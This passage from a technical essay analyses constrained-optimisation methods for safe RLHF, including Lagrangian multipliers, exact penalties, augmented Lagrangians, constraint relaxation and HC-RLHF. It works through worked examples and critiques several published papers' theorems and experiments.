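| 2 | 12% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 18% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With the multiplier capped at 5, even the feasible threshold of 0.249 would give the same row, because its optimal multiplier is 13.0. So a developer who picks a cap for numerical convenience may also be deciding how safe the model will be.

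With several constraints, the policy also depends on whether the cap applies to each multiplier or to their sum. Suppose there are two responses, the first with slacks of 1 and −2 and the second with slacks of −2 and 1. The first earns 2 more in reward, the reference policy gives them equally often, and $\beta = 1$. Capping each multiplier at 1 penalises the sum of the violations, which is 1 for every policy that gives the first response between one third and two thirds of the time. The reward therefore determines the choice within that range, and the policy gives the first response two thirds of the time, which meets the first constraint and violates the second by 1. Capping the sum of the multipliers at 1 penalises only the larger violation, so the policy gives the responses equally often and violates each constraint by 0.5.

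### When a finite weight is exact

A penalty is exact if some finite weight $w$ makes the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the standard condition for a penalty on the sum of the violations, which is that $w$ must exceed the largest optimal multiplier. The convex case has a short proof. Let $v_i$ be a policy's violation of constraint $i$, or zero if it meets that constraint. When there is no duality gap, no policy has a Lagrangian above $P^\star$ at $\lambda^\star$, so

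$$f(\pi) - w \sum_i v_i \;\le\; P^\star - \sum_i (w - \lambda_i^\star)\, v_i .$$

If $w$ exceeds every $\lambda_i^\star$, a policy with any violation scores below $P^\star$. The constrained optimum scores exactly $P^\star$, so it wins.

With a threshold of 0 in the running example, the optimal multiplier is 1.98. If the penalty applies only to violations, a weight of 1.5 leaves a shortfall of 0.16, while weights of 2, 20 and 2,000 all give the constrained optimum. In theory, then, a developer can safely set this weight too high. A fixed weight on the plain safety score keeps rewarding safety after the policy has met the threshold. At a weight of 3, it would push the average safety score to 0.14 and reduce reward more than the constraint requires.

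The theorem doesn't remove the need for a bounded multiplier, though. If a finite weight $w$ is exact, the equivalence with a capped multiplier implies that the dual function reaches $P^\star$ at some multiplier between 0 and $w$, which is then a finite optimal multiplier. For the finite problems considered here, an exact weight exists if and only if a finite optimal multiplier does, and strict feasibility is the usual way to guarantee one. More generally, *Exact penalty functions with multidimensional penalty parameter and adaptive penalty updates* (2021) obtains local exactness from two conditions. The first is Robinson's constraint qualification, which for ordinary convex inequalities amounts to strict feasibility (Slater's condition). The second is a Lipschitz objective, meaning one that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. *A Unified Regularity Condition for Optimal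 Control* (2026) also lists a Lipschitz objective near the feasible set among its sufficient conditions.

The KL penalty fails the Lipschitz condition at the edge of the policy set. Consider prompt 1 under rectified cost, where only a policy that never complies is feasible. If the policy complies with probability $p$, the objective rises with $p$ at a rate of

$$2 - \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A penalty of weight $w$ pushes $p$ down only until this rate equals $w$. That gives the same tilted policy as before, which still complies with probability $1/(1 + e^{w-2})$, so no finite weight is exact. Without the KL penalty the rate would be 2 everywhere, and any weight above 2 would eliminate compliance completely.

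According to *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018), a penalty term generally also needs a kink at the solution to be exact. A squared violation has no kink, and its slope goes to zero as the violation does, so small violations are barely penalized. With a threshold of 0 in the running example, subtracting $\tfrac{w}{2}v^2$ leaves a shortfall of 0.15 at $w = 10$ and 0.019 at $w = 100$.

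Because of the kink, the gradient at a weight of 20 contains either 20 times the safety term or none of it, depending on which side of the threshold the policy is on. With a threshold of 0, the policy stays near the optimum only if the safety term is active in about one update in ten, so that its average weight matches the multiplier of 1.98. Training therefore needs small steps to keep the policy from jumping back and forth across the threshold.

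### Certifiable Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies this idea to language models. It drops the multiplier updates of Safe RLHF and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - d,\; 0\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$, plus the usual KL penalty. It also replaces the cost model with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, whose output is a probability between 0 and 1.

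The paper claims that this guarantees feasibility, but its theorem is weaker. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for the penalised problem exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The proof compares this policy with the constrained optimum, so it assumes that the constraint is feasible. It also assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative reward, which the theorem doesn't state, and the bound can fail without this assumption. Suppose there are two possible responses, a safe one with reward −1 that meets the limit exactly and an unsafe one with reward 1 that exceeds it by 0.15. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, the theorem bounds the violation at 0.1. But always giving the unsafe response has a penalised score of −0.5, while always giving the safe one scores −1, so the best policy exceeds the limit by 0.15.

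The proof leaves out the KL penalty too. All three problems have the same repair. Compare the penalised optimum $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$, and write $v$ for a policy's violation:

$$v(\hat\pi) \;\le\; v(\pi') + \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\lambda}.$$

Choosing a feasible policy as $\pi'$ bounds the violation, and choosing the policy with the least violation extends the guarantee to infeasible problems. Strict feasibility isn't needed, because the developer has agreed to tolerate a small violation. This seems to me the most useful form of the guarantee, but it applies only to the global optimum of the penalised problem under the learned cost, which training may not find. The same guarantee holds for a Lagrangian method whose multiplier is capped at $\lambda$, which undercuts the paper's claim that Lagrangian methods can't have such a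 guarantee.

The training settings make the certificate even less informative. They set $\lambda = 20$ and clip scores at 50. With $R_{\max} = 50$, even the original theorem would allow a violation of 2.5, though the cost can't exceed 1. The listed limits $d$ are −0.4 and −0.5, which no policy can meet if the cost is a probability. The penalty would then always be active, and the method would reduce to training on $r - 20c$, with the kind of fixed weight that constrained methods are meant to replace. The minus signs may be misprints, since the paper elsewhere treats a cost of 0.5 as the safety boundary.

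Its experiments are more persuasive than its theorem. The researchers trained a policy for each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators then judged the policies' answers to the paper's own prompts and to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test of attempts to get around safety training.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
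|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| new classifier | multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| new classifier | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

On JailbreakBench, the fixed penalty adds 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. The first gain is about two standard errors and the second more than five, counting only the error from sampling prompts. WildGuard, an external safety classifier, gives similar differences. In head-to-head comparisons on 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the full method to Safe RLHF for harmlessness 677 times and preferred Safe RLHF 455 times. Against SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, the counts were closer, at 554 to 509.

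I doubt the kink explains most of the gain. Safe RLHF divides its updates by $1 + \lambda$ and the new method doesn't, so the two methods differ in step size as well as in how they treat violations. The fixed weight of 20 may also be larger than the multiplier it replaced. In a separate test with the weight at 30, the paper's cost model rated every answer safe, but many answers lost much of their reward.

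### Penalising the average or the average penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* penalises $\max(\mathbb{E}[c] - d, 0)$, whereas RePO penalises $\mathbb{E}[\max(c, 0)]$. If $d = 0$ and two equally likely answers have costs −3 and 1, the first penalty is 0 and the second is 0.5. In general, the second is at least as large as the first, by Jensen's inequality.

The first form can have an exact finite weight, but it lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. The second prevents this offsetting, but with a KL penalty, usually no finite weight is exact. The new classifier makes the choice between them matter less. Its costs can't be negative, so a very safe answer offsets little more than a merely safe one, and a limit of, say, 0.05 on the average cost works much like the small allowance for rectified cost.

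*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues against enforcing safety on each sample because doing so would require a worst-case constraint over all responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". That is a fair objection to penalising the single worst response, but it doesn't apply to penalising the average of $\max(c, 0)$, which can be done with sampled responses, without searching for the worst one. The paper itself uses a per-response penalty when it picks the best of several candidate answers at run time.

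In practice the two forms are also less distinct, because the training code applies the maximum to the average cost of each batch. Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe, each with a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.25. The policy meets the limit, but 18% of random batches of four contain at least two unsafe answers and trigger the penalty. Smaller batches bring the method closer to a per-response penalty, and the two are identical when each batch contains one response.

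### The augmented Lagrangian

An augmented Lagrangian keeps the multiplier and adds a squared penalty. Write $g = -\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$ for the signed violation, which is negative when there is slack. The method maximises

$$f(\pi) - \frac{[\lambda + \alpha g]_+^2 - \lambda^2}{2\alpha}$$

and then replaces $\lambda$ with $[\lambda + \alpha g]_+$. Unless the slack exceeds $\lambda/\alpha$, the subtracted term is $\lambda g + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} g^2$. The squared part alone would leave a shortfall, but the multiplier takes over its work as training proceeds, so $\alpha$ doesn't have to go to infinity.

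The quadratic term helps when the problem isn't convex. In the earlier picture, the dual corresponds to tilting a straight line that must stay above the graph of the best value $P$ against the threshold shift. If the graph has a dent at zero shift, the line rests on the humps beside it, leaving a duality gap between the line and the bottom of the dent. The quadratic term bends the line into an upward-opening parabola, which can reach into the dent if it is narrow enough.

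When minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$, for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, no fixed weight on $\sin x$ gives the right answer of 30 degrees. An augmented Lagrangian with $\lambda \approx 0.58$ and $\alpha = 5$ does, and so does a penalty on violations alone if its weight exceeds 1.73. This threshold is three times the multiplier at the solution. It is higher than the multiplier because the problem is not convex, so a weight just above the multiplier guarantees only a local optimum.

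Hounie and colleagues use augmented Lagrangians because the problem is non-convex in the weights of a language model. They rely on their earlier paper, *AL-CoLe* (2025), which argues that constrained learning problems are fully learnable in a formal sense, where previous work had shown only near-learnability. Under its conditions, the weights that minimise the augmented loss on the training data, at the best $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, approximately solve the constrained problem. Finding those weights is itself a non-convex problem. In practice the researchers take a few gradient steps per multiplier update. They don't know in advance how large $\alpha$ has to be, but their results were not very sensitive to it.

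In the safety experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to refuse every harmful prompt and avoid refusing harmless ones. The table compares three formulations on test data. The violation column shows the constraint loss averaged over the worst 5% of samples, and the last column shows the average KL divergence, the quantity to be minimised in training.

| Formulation | Worst 5% of violations | Average objective (lower is better) |
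|---|---|---|
| fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| average constraint | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| augmented, one multiplier per sample | 0.09 | 0.19 |

In a separate search-ranking task, raising the fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones nearly unchanged. Both comparisons are probably better evidence about giving each sample its own multiplier than about the quadratic term.

For a convex problem, the augmented method has the same optimal multipliers as the ordinary one, so it can't supply a finite multiplier to a borderline problem that lacks one. When a finite multiplier exists, the augmented method can reach it much faster. With a threshold of 0.249 in the running example and $\alpha = 1{,}000$, exact updates take $\lambda$ from 0 to 8.5, 10.7, 11.7, 12.2 and 12.5, against a target of 13.0. The plain loop with a step of 1 reaches only 11.1 after 1,000 updates. The augmented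 method also avoids the overshoot that a large step causes in the plain loop, because it measures the violation after the policy has responded to the quadratic term. But it also multiplies measurement errors by $\alpha$, so the sampling error of about 0.07 assumed earlier could throw a single update off by about 70.

### What happens when no policy is feasible

The quadratic term changes how policies are scored but doesn't make any new policies available. So when no policy meets every constraint, the multiplier still grows without limit, as it does without the quadratic term.

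The policies can still converge to something sensible. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (Dai and Zhang, 2021) extends a result that Chiche and Gilbert proved for quadratic problems. (This Dai is not the first author of *Safe RLHF*.) The paper studies shifts, the amounts by which the constraints would have to be loosened for a given solution to satisfy them. For infeasible convex problems that meet the paper's conditions, the multipliers diverge, but the size of the shift never increases from one update to the next, and the shifts converge to the smallest possible one, measured by the sum of squares. The method also approximately finds the solution with the best objective among those with the least violation. The plain multiplier loop has a similar limit, but the result given earlier covers only the average of its policies, whereas this one covers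 the latest solution.

Dai and Zhang's theorem requires the problem with minimally loosened constraints to have an optimal multiplier. That problem is never strictly feasible, since any room to spare would mean that a smaller loosening was enough, and they note that the usual Slater conditions fail there. The assumption holds for the two conflicting responses, because the best compromise is an equal mixture of both. It fails for the running example with a threshold of 0.3, because loosening by 0.05 gives the borderline threshold of 0.25, which has no finite multiplier under the KL penalty. The shortfall still converges to 0.05 in that example, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

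The theorem also requires the method to solve each penalised problem exactly, and it assumes the objective is finite and smooth everywhere, which a KL penalty on probabilities is not. More importantly, it covers only convex problems. Dai and Zhang leave the non-convex case to future work, so their result does not show that a neural network trained this way reaches the least possible violation. Training could stop at weights where no small change reduces the violation, even though very different weights would reduce or eliminate it. A developer would then see the multiplier grow and the violation level off in the training curves, just as in a truly infeasible problem.

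## Relaxing constraints and choosing a compromise

When no policy meets every constraint, an augmented Lagrangian method moves toward a policy that minimizes the sum of squared violations. The safety requirements give no reason to prefer this measure, and other measures can lead to very different policies.

### One prompt and two rules

Suppose a safety rule requires a model to refuse an ambiguous prompt with probability at least 0.9, while an over-refusal rule limits that probability to at most 0.2. A model that refuses with probability $\rho$ between these values violates the safety rule by $0.9 - \rho$ and the over-refusal rule by $\rho - 0.2$.

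| What the developer minimises | Resulting refusal probability |
|---|---|
| Sum of the violations | anything from 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Sum of the squared violations | 0.55 |
| Largest violation | 0.55 |
| Safety violation first, then over-refusal | 0.9 |
| Over-refusal violation first, then safety | 0.2 |

The sum of the violations is 0.7 throughout the range, so the outcome depends on the reward and the KL penalty. Minimizing the sum of squared violations and minimizing the largest violation give the same result here only because there are two rules. If the prompt appears twice among those the model must answer, minimizing the sum of squares gives 0.43, while minimizing the largest violation still gives 0.55. Near-duplicates in a dataset can therefore shift the compromise.

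The scale on which the rules are written also affects the compromise, as it affected the multiplier loop, even though it doesn't change which policies satisfy each rule. If the developer writes both rules in terms of the logarithm of the refusal probability, the sum of squared violations is smallest when the model refuses with probability $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.42$. With the logarithm of the compliance probability, it is smallest when the model refuses with probability 0.72.

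A refusal probability of 0.55 may also be a poor compromise in practice. If each attempt is independent, a malicious user who sends the prompt five times gets an answer with probability 95%, compared with 41% at a refusal probability of 0.9. Legitimate users are refused more than half the time. A developer who could quantify the harm of each mistake would rarely choose an intermediate value, because expected harm is linear in $\rho$ and so is lowest at one end of the range. Choosing a loss function therefore involves a value judgement about which policy is "least unsafe", even if no one discusses it.

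Language models can also resolve conflicts between instructions using an order of priority that nobody deliberately chose. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on 444 sets of instructions that provably can't all be followed. All the models gave up the same kinds of instruction. For example, they followed prohibitions over requirements, and wrote natural prose over an imposed structure. These instructions concerned wording and format, so the order of priority may be different for safety rules.

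### Putting a price on relaxation

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, proposed a way to adjust the thresholds during training. The developer states the thresholds as before, but training may loosen each constraint $i$ by an amount $u_i \ge 0$ at a price. With a price of $\kappa u_i^2$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\; u \ge 0}\; f(\pi) - \kappa \sum_i u_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i] + u_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

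In the Lagrangian, the terms that contain $u_i$ are $\lambda_i u_i - \kappa u_i^2$. Setting the derivative $\lambda_i - 2\kappa u_i$ to zero gives

$$u_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{2\kappa}.$$

At this value the two terms add up to $\lambda_i^2/(4\kappa)$, so the new dual function is

$$D_\kappa(\lambda) = D(\lambda) + \frac{1}{4\kappa}\sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

The factor of 2 depends on how the relaxation penalty is scaled. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses $\tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$ and gets $u = \lambda/\beta$.

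Loosening a constraint slightly raises the best achievable objective at a rate of $\lambda_i$ and the penalty for loosening at a rate of $2\kappa u_i$. Training reaches the optimum by loosening the constraint until the two rates are equal. *Resilient Constrained Learning* calls this balance a resilient equilibrium and proves that it exists and is unique when the problem's best value is a convex function of the relaxation and the penalty is strictly convex.

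Relaxation also removes the need for the original problem to be strictly feasible. Any policy with a finite objective strictly satisfies the relaxed constraints once each $u_i$ exceeds the policy's violation of constraint $i$, so the relaxed problem always has a Slater policy. When scores are bounded, the multipliers stay finite because $D$ falls at most linearly as they grow, and the quadratic term added in the new dual function eventually outweighs any linear fall.

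With the infeasible threshold of 0.3 in the two-prompt example, relaxation gives these results:

| Price $\kappa$ | Multiplier | Relaxation $u$ | Average safety score | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | below 0.001 |

As the penalty on violations rises, the policy approaches the smallest possible violation and loses almost all its reward. With a single constraint, every policy in the table is a tilted policy that capping the multiplier could also have produced. Setting the penalty selects a point on the same path of tilted policies, so the developer still has to choose how much safety to give up.

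Since relaxation costs something, $u_i$ never exceeds the violation it has to cover. The relaxed problem is therefore equivalent to subtracting $\kappa$ times each squared violation from the objective. The multiplier form has a practical advantage when the developer estimates slack from samples. Squaring a noisy average overstates the violation on average, whereas the multiplier form uses the average itself. Its update is

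$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \left[\lambda_i - \eta\left(\hat h_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\kappa}\right)\right]_+,$$

which is the ordinary loop with the same kind of shrinking term that Lu and colleagues add to stabilise the multiplier.

A quadratic penalty on relaxation loosens feasible constraints too, because the first small amount of relaxation adds almost nothing to the penalty. In the example, a threshold of 0 is comfortably feasible, but at $\kappa = 5$ the policy misses it by 0.15. A linear penalty $\gamma u$ avoids this, since it does not relax a constraint whose optimal multiplier is below $\gamma$. But a linear penalty is equivalent to a fixed penalty on violations, so it also lacks an exact weight near the border.

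Combining the two as $\gamma u + \kappa u^2$ gives

$$u_i = \frac{\max(\lambda_i - \gamma,\, 0)}{2\kappa}.$$

With $\gamma = 3$ and $\kappa = 50$, the policy meets the threshold of 0 exactly, and the threshold of 0.3 loosens by 0.058. This penalty seems a better default for safety constraints than a purely quadratic one, because it loosens only constraints whose multiplier exceeds a stated level.

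### Relief for the costliest constraints

Because $u_i$ is proportional to $\lambda_i$, the constraints that reduce the objective most at the margin are relaxed the most. *Resilient Constrained Learning* presents this as an advantage and calls it "a natural choice". It probably is in the paper's experiments, which concern image classifiers that should ignore changes such as rotation, and models trained across users with different data. In these settings, a constraint that greatly reduces the objective may well rest on a wrong guess about the data.

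With safety constraints, the cost may instead come from a reward model that values dangerous help. In the conflict between the two refusal rules, suppose that complying earns $R$ more than refusing, and leave out the KL penalty. The relaxed problem is then to maximise

$$-R\rho - \kappa\big[(0.9-\rho)^2 + (\rho-0.2)^2\big].$$

For prices high enough to keep $\rho$ between the two thresholds, the solution is

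$$\rho = 0.55 - \frac{R}{4\kappa}.$$

With $R = \kappa = 1$, the model refuses with probability 0.30. The safety rule loosens by 0.6 and the over-refusal rule by only 0.1. The higher the reward model scores the dangerous answer, the more the safety rule loosens. If the constraint against the gravest harm is also the one that reduces reward the most, penalizing all relaxations equally weakens it the most.

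The developer can counter this by setting a separate penalty weight for relaxing each constraint. With $R = 1$, a weight of 20 on the safety rule and 1 on the over-refusal rule, the refusal probability rises to 0.84. The developer can also forbid any relaxation of the most serious constraints and relax only the others. This requires a policy that strictly satisfies the unrelaxed constraints, and the same policy strictly satisfies every constraint once the others are loosened enough. Refusing everything is often such a policy when the unrelaxed constraints only limit harm. With either approach, the developer must decide in advance which harms matter most, a decision that is only implicit in equal weights.

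### Refusal constraints on every training prompt

The most direct test of relaxation in a language model comes from the per-sample experiments of Hounie and colleagues in *Every Sample Counts*. Their objective is to stay close, in KL divergence, to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions. The constraints run in both directions: the probability of a standard refusal must be high on every harmful prompt and low on every harmless one. The relaxed version charges a quadratic price for each sample's relaxation. (The paper writes $\beta$ for the price called $\kappa$ here.)

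The starting model was Llama-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 long answers from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers with human safety labels. The researchers took 4,200 examples from each of three categories: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. They compared their method with a fixed penalty, average constraints and SafeDPO.

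The table shows some of the settings they tested. A refusal is an answer that opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Harmless answers are those that a published cost model scored below zero on a separate set of prompts. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers with the starting model's, and the win rate is corrected for answer length.

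| Method | Refusals of harmful prompts | Harmless answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| SafeDPO, safest setting | 74.7% | 78.6% | 15.7% |
| Average constraint, loose | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, tight | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Per-sample, no relaxation | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
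| Per-sample, price 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Per-sample, price 10 | 49.3% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Per-sample, price 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

Hard per-sample constraints made the model much safer but lowered its win rate by five points. Their worst violations were also much smaller than those under average constraints in the earlier comparison. But the tight average constraint reached almost the same share of harmless answers, with a win rate 3.8 points lower. A gap of that size could easily change with another training run.

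Reliability may be the stronger argument for per-sample constraints. A second summary in the paper, which includes the spread of results, reports 96 ± 2% harmless answers for the hard per-sample method, and 77 ± 2% and 60 ± 1% when violations carry penalties of 20 and 10. The tight average constraint gets 78 ± 30%, a spread wide enough to suggest that some of its runs went badly wrong.

Relaxing the constraints quickly reduced safety. Lowering the penalty on relaxation to 5 recovered nearly all the lost win rate, but the model then refused only about a fifth of the harmful prompts. The formula for $u$ predicts this. The objective rewards closeness to a model that refused none of these prompts, so the refusal constraints lower the objective most and are relaxed most.

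Hounie and colleagues argue that relaxed constraints beat average constraints on both safety and helpfulness when refusal rates are high. The safety claim depends on how safety is measured. Compared with the medium average constraint, the relaxed version with a price of 20 has a slightly higher refusal rate and win rate, but its share of harmless answers is 11 points lower. In a separate task, a model had to decide whether to call a software tool, ask for more information or say that it couldn't help. The relaxed version matched or slightly beat the hard one for both models they trained.

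The learned multipliers may have contributed little to these results, which probably came mostly from penalising each sample's squared violation separately. The training settings imply about ten updates per sample, each adding the current violation to the multiplier, so a violation that stayed at 0.1 would build up a multiplier of about 1. The quadratic term, with a weight of 1,000 on the squared violation, would have a gradient of 200 at that violation. The search-ranking experiment also supports this explanation. Cutting the multiplier's step size to 0.001 lowered the plain Lagrangian's ranking score to 0.488, but the augmented version stayed above 0.72.

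The same applies to the relaxed runs. If the quadratic term has weight $\alpha$ and the relaxation has price $\kappa$, the best relaxation with all multipliers at zero leaves a penalty of

$$\frac{\alpha\kappa}{\alpha+\kappa}$$

times the squared violation. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and $\kappa = 10$ this weight is 9.9, while solving the relaxed problem exactly would give 10. There is almost nothing left for the multipliers to add.

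The thresholds also need care because the constraints apply to the average log-probability per token of a standard refusal. Averaging makes short and long refusals comparable but changes what a violation means. One setting requires an average of at least −0.24 on harmful prompts and at most −2 on harmless ones. For a ten-token refusal, these limits correspond to probabilities of 9% and about two in a billion for that exact wording. If one prompt carried both constraints, the sum of squared violations would be smallest halfway between them, at −1.12. The model would then give that refusal about once in 73,000 attempts, which few people would consider a compromise. The paper also lists thresholds of 0.08 and 0.16, which no log-probability can reach. The minus signs are probably missing, since the hard constraints would otherwise be infeasible on every harmful prompt.

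For the relaxed problem, the paper proves that the augmented Lagrangian has no duality gap on the training data, even though the problem is not convex in the model's weights. The proof assumes a bounded objective, continuous losses and a closed, bounded set of weights. It needs no assumption like strict feasibility, because a large enough relaxation lets any weights satisfy the relaxed constraints. It does not show that training finds the best weights or that the constraints hold on new prompts. The version of the shrinking term to implement is the one in the appendix proof, because the main text and the printed update rule divide the term by an extra factor of the price, which would make training stricter than a stated price above 1 implies.

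Per-sample constraints failed to generalise to new prompts when the researchers trained on a different safety dataset. They changed the losses on the training data but left those on the test data almost unchanged. The successful experiment covered only three kinds of harm and one 7-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so it barely tests how the model treats harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

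### Priorities, corrected data and allowances

Relaxation at least gives the developer a number for each constraint it loosened. Other responses to infeasibility leave different information behind:

| Response | Result when the constraints conflict | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | a compromise model | how far each constraint loosened |
| Strict priority | a model that favours the top constraint | the least possible violation at each level |
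| Removing or relabelling data | a model for the remaining constraints | only what the developer records |
| Allowing a fraction of violations | a model, if the fraction is large enough | how often violations occur, not how severe they are |
| Safety test before release | usually no model | that the model failed, not why |

Strict priority means minimising the violation of the most important constraint, then using lower priorities only to choose among the policies that tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares this with constraints and penalties in a task where an agent can reach its target faster by crossing an unsafe area. The agent takes the shortcut under a penalty or a constraint that tolerates some risk, but goes around the unsafe area when safety has strict priority.

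For a language model, strict priority works well when the top constraint is feasible, because many policies then have zero violation and we can choose the most helpful one. When the top constraint is infeasible, a single policy may have the smallest violation, and helpfulness then has no effect on the choice. In the two-prompt example with a threshold of 0.3, strict priority leads to the same unhelpful policy as an ever-growing multiplier.

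A small tolerance fixes much of this problem. In the example, accepting a violation of up to 0.10, twice the minimum, lowers the threshold to 0.2 and makes the optimisation problem strictly feasible. With several levels, the developer can repeat this step for each one, carrying forward the least violation plus a tolerance. The results show which requirement failed first and by how much, although each level may need a separate optimisation.

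Removing or relabelling data is the right response when the conflict comes from a mistake. Hounie and colleagues kept only BeaverTails examples that more than two annotators had labelled and on which all of them agreed. This reduces errors, but it also removes the prompts on which people reasonably disagree, where conflicts are most likely. Their held-out refusal prompts came from the same filtered set, so the 99.8% refusal rate doesn't cover those harder cases.

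Per-sample relaxations can help find faulty labels. A developer can sort the training prompts by $u$ and have people review those with the largest values. A mislabelled harmless question would appear near the top, but so might a correctly labelled dangerous request if the reward model gives a much higher reward for answering it than for refusing. Automatically deleting both kinds of prompt would remove some of the most important safety data. Unless the developer records what was removed and why, the conflict will not be visible in the final results.

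The developer can also allow a stated fraction of violations. If the fraction applies to responses, the developer can score each unsafe response 1 and each safe one 0, then cap the average score at, say, 0.01. This is an ordinary average constraint, and it is strictly feasible whenever some policy gives unsafe responses less than 1% of the time.

If the fraction applies to prompts, the problem is no longer convex. Suppose there are two prompts and a developer allows violations on at most one. A policy that violates the constraint only on prompt 1 is allowed, and so is one that violates it only on prompt 2, but an equal mixture of the two might violate it on both. Without convexity, the usual proof that there is no duality gap doesn't apply.

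Hounie and colleagues object that such an allowance treats all violations alike, so a violation can be arbitrarily large as long as it is rare. Training will also tend to use the allowance where breaking the rule increases reward the most. Relaxing the constraints that most reduce reward has the same weakness, but here a severe violation uses no more of the allowance than a mild one. A developer could reduce the danger by setting a separate, much smaller allowance for grave harms, or by capping severity as well as frequency.

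### Returning no model

All of these methods may return a model that misses a requirement the developer cares about. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, called HC-RLHF, can instead return no model. It sets aside some prompts, trains a candidate on the rest, and uses the candidate's costs on the held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

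To make a model more likely to pass the final test, training uses a stricter constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit. With an error level $\delta$ of 0.1, the final test guarantees that the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model that violates the average constraint. In an infeasible problem every candidate violates the constraint, so the method returns nothing at least 90% of the time, regardless of how the multipliers change during training.

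The guarantee holds only if the test prompts are independent and resemble those in deployment. The sample average must also be approximately normally distributed, though the paper gives an alternative for bounded costs. The guarantee covers only a constraint on the average learned cost, so the weaknesses described earlier still apply.

To pass reliably, a policy's true average cost must be somewhat below the limit. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the developer tests 4,000 responses with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.2 above the measured average. A model whose true average is 0.2 below the limit passes about half the time, and one 0.4 below passes about 90% of the time. If the best policy barely meets the limit, the developer will therefore usually end up with no model, even if training finds that policy.

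HC-RLHF never used its option to return nothing in the published experiments. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed the test and was safe on a larger held-out dataset. This is consistent with the guarantee, but it doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe candidates. In a second experiment, with one run at each of five cost limits, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, so infeasibility can't explain Safe RLHF's failures.

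"No Solution Found" also doesn't show whether the constraints are infeasible, the training was poor, or there was too little test data. A developer would still need to run the feasibility tests, and may be tempted to adjust the settings and try again. If ten candidates are all unsafe, and each is tested on fresh data with a 10% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%. Dividing the error level by the number of planned attempts keeps the overall risk to at most 10%, as long as no attempt reuses the test data.

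The fallback needs its own safety check. "No Solution Found" counts as a safe result in the theory, and the paper suggests that the developer might then go back to a base model. But that model may be less safe than the candidate that failed, in which case the guarantee holds only if the developer deploys nothing.
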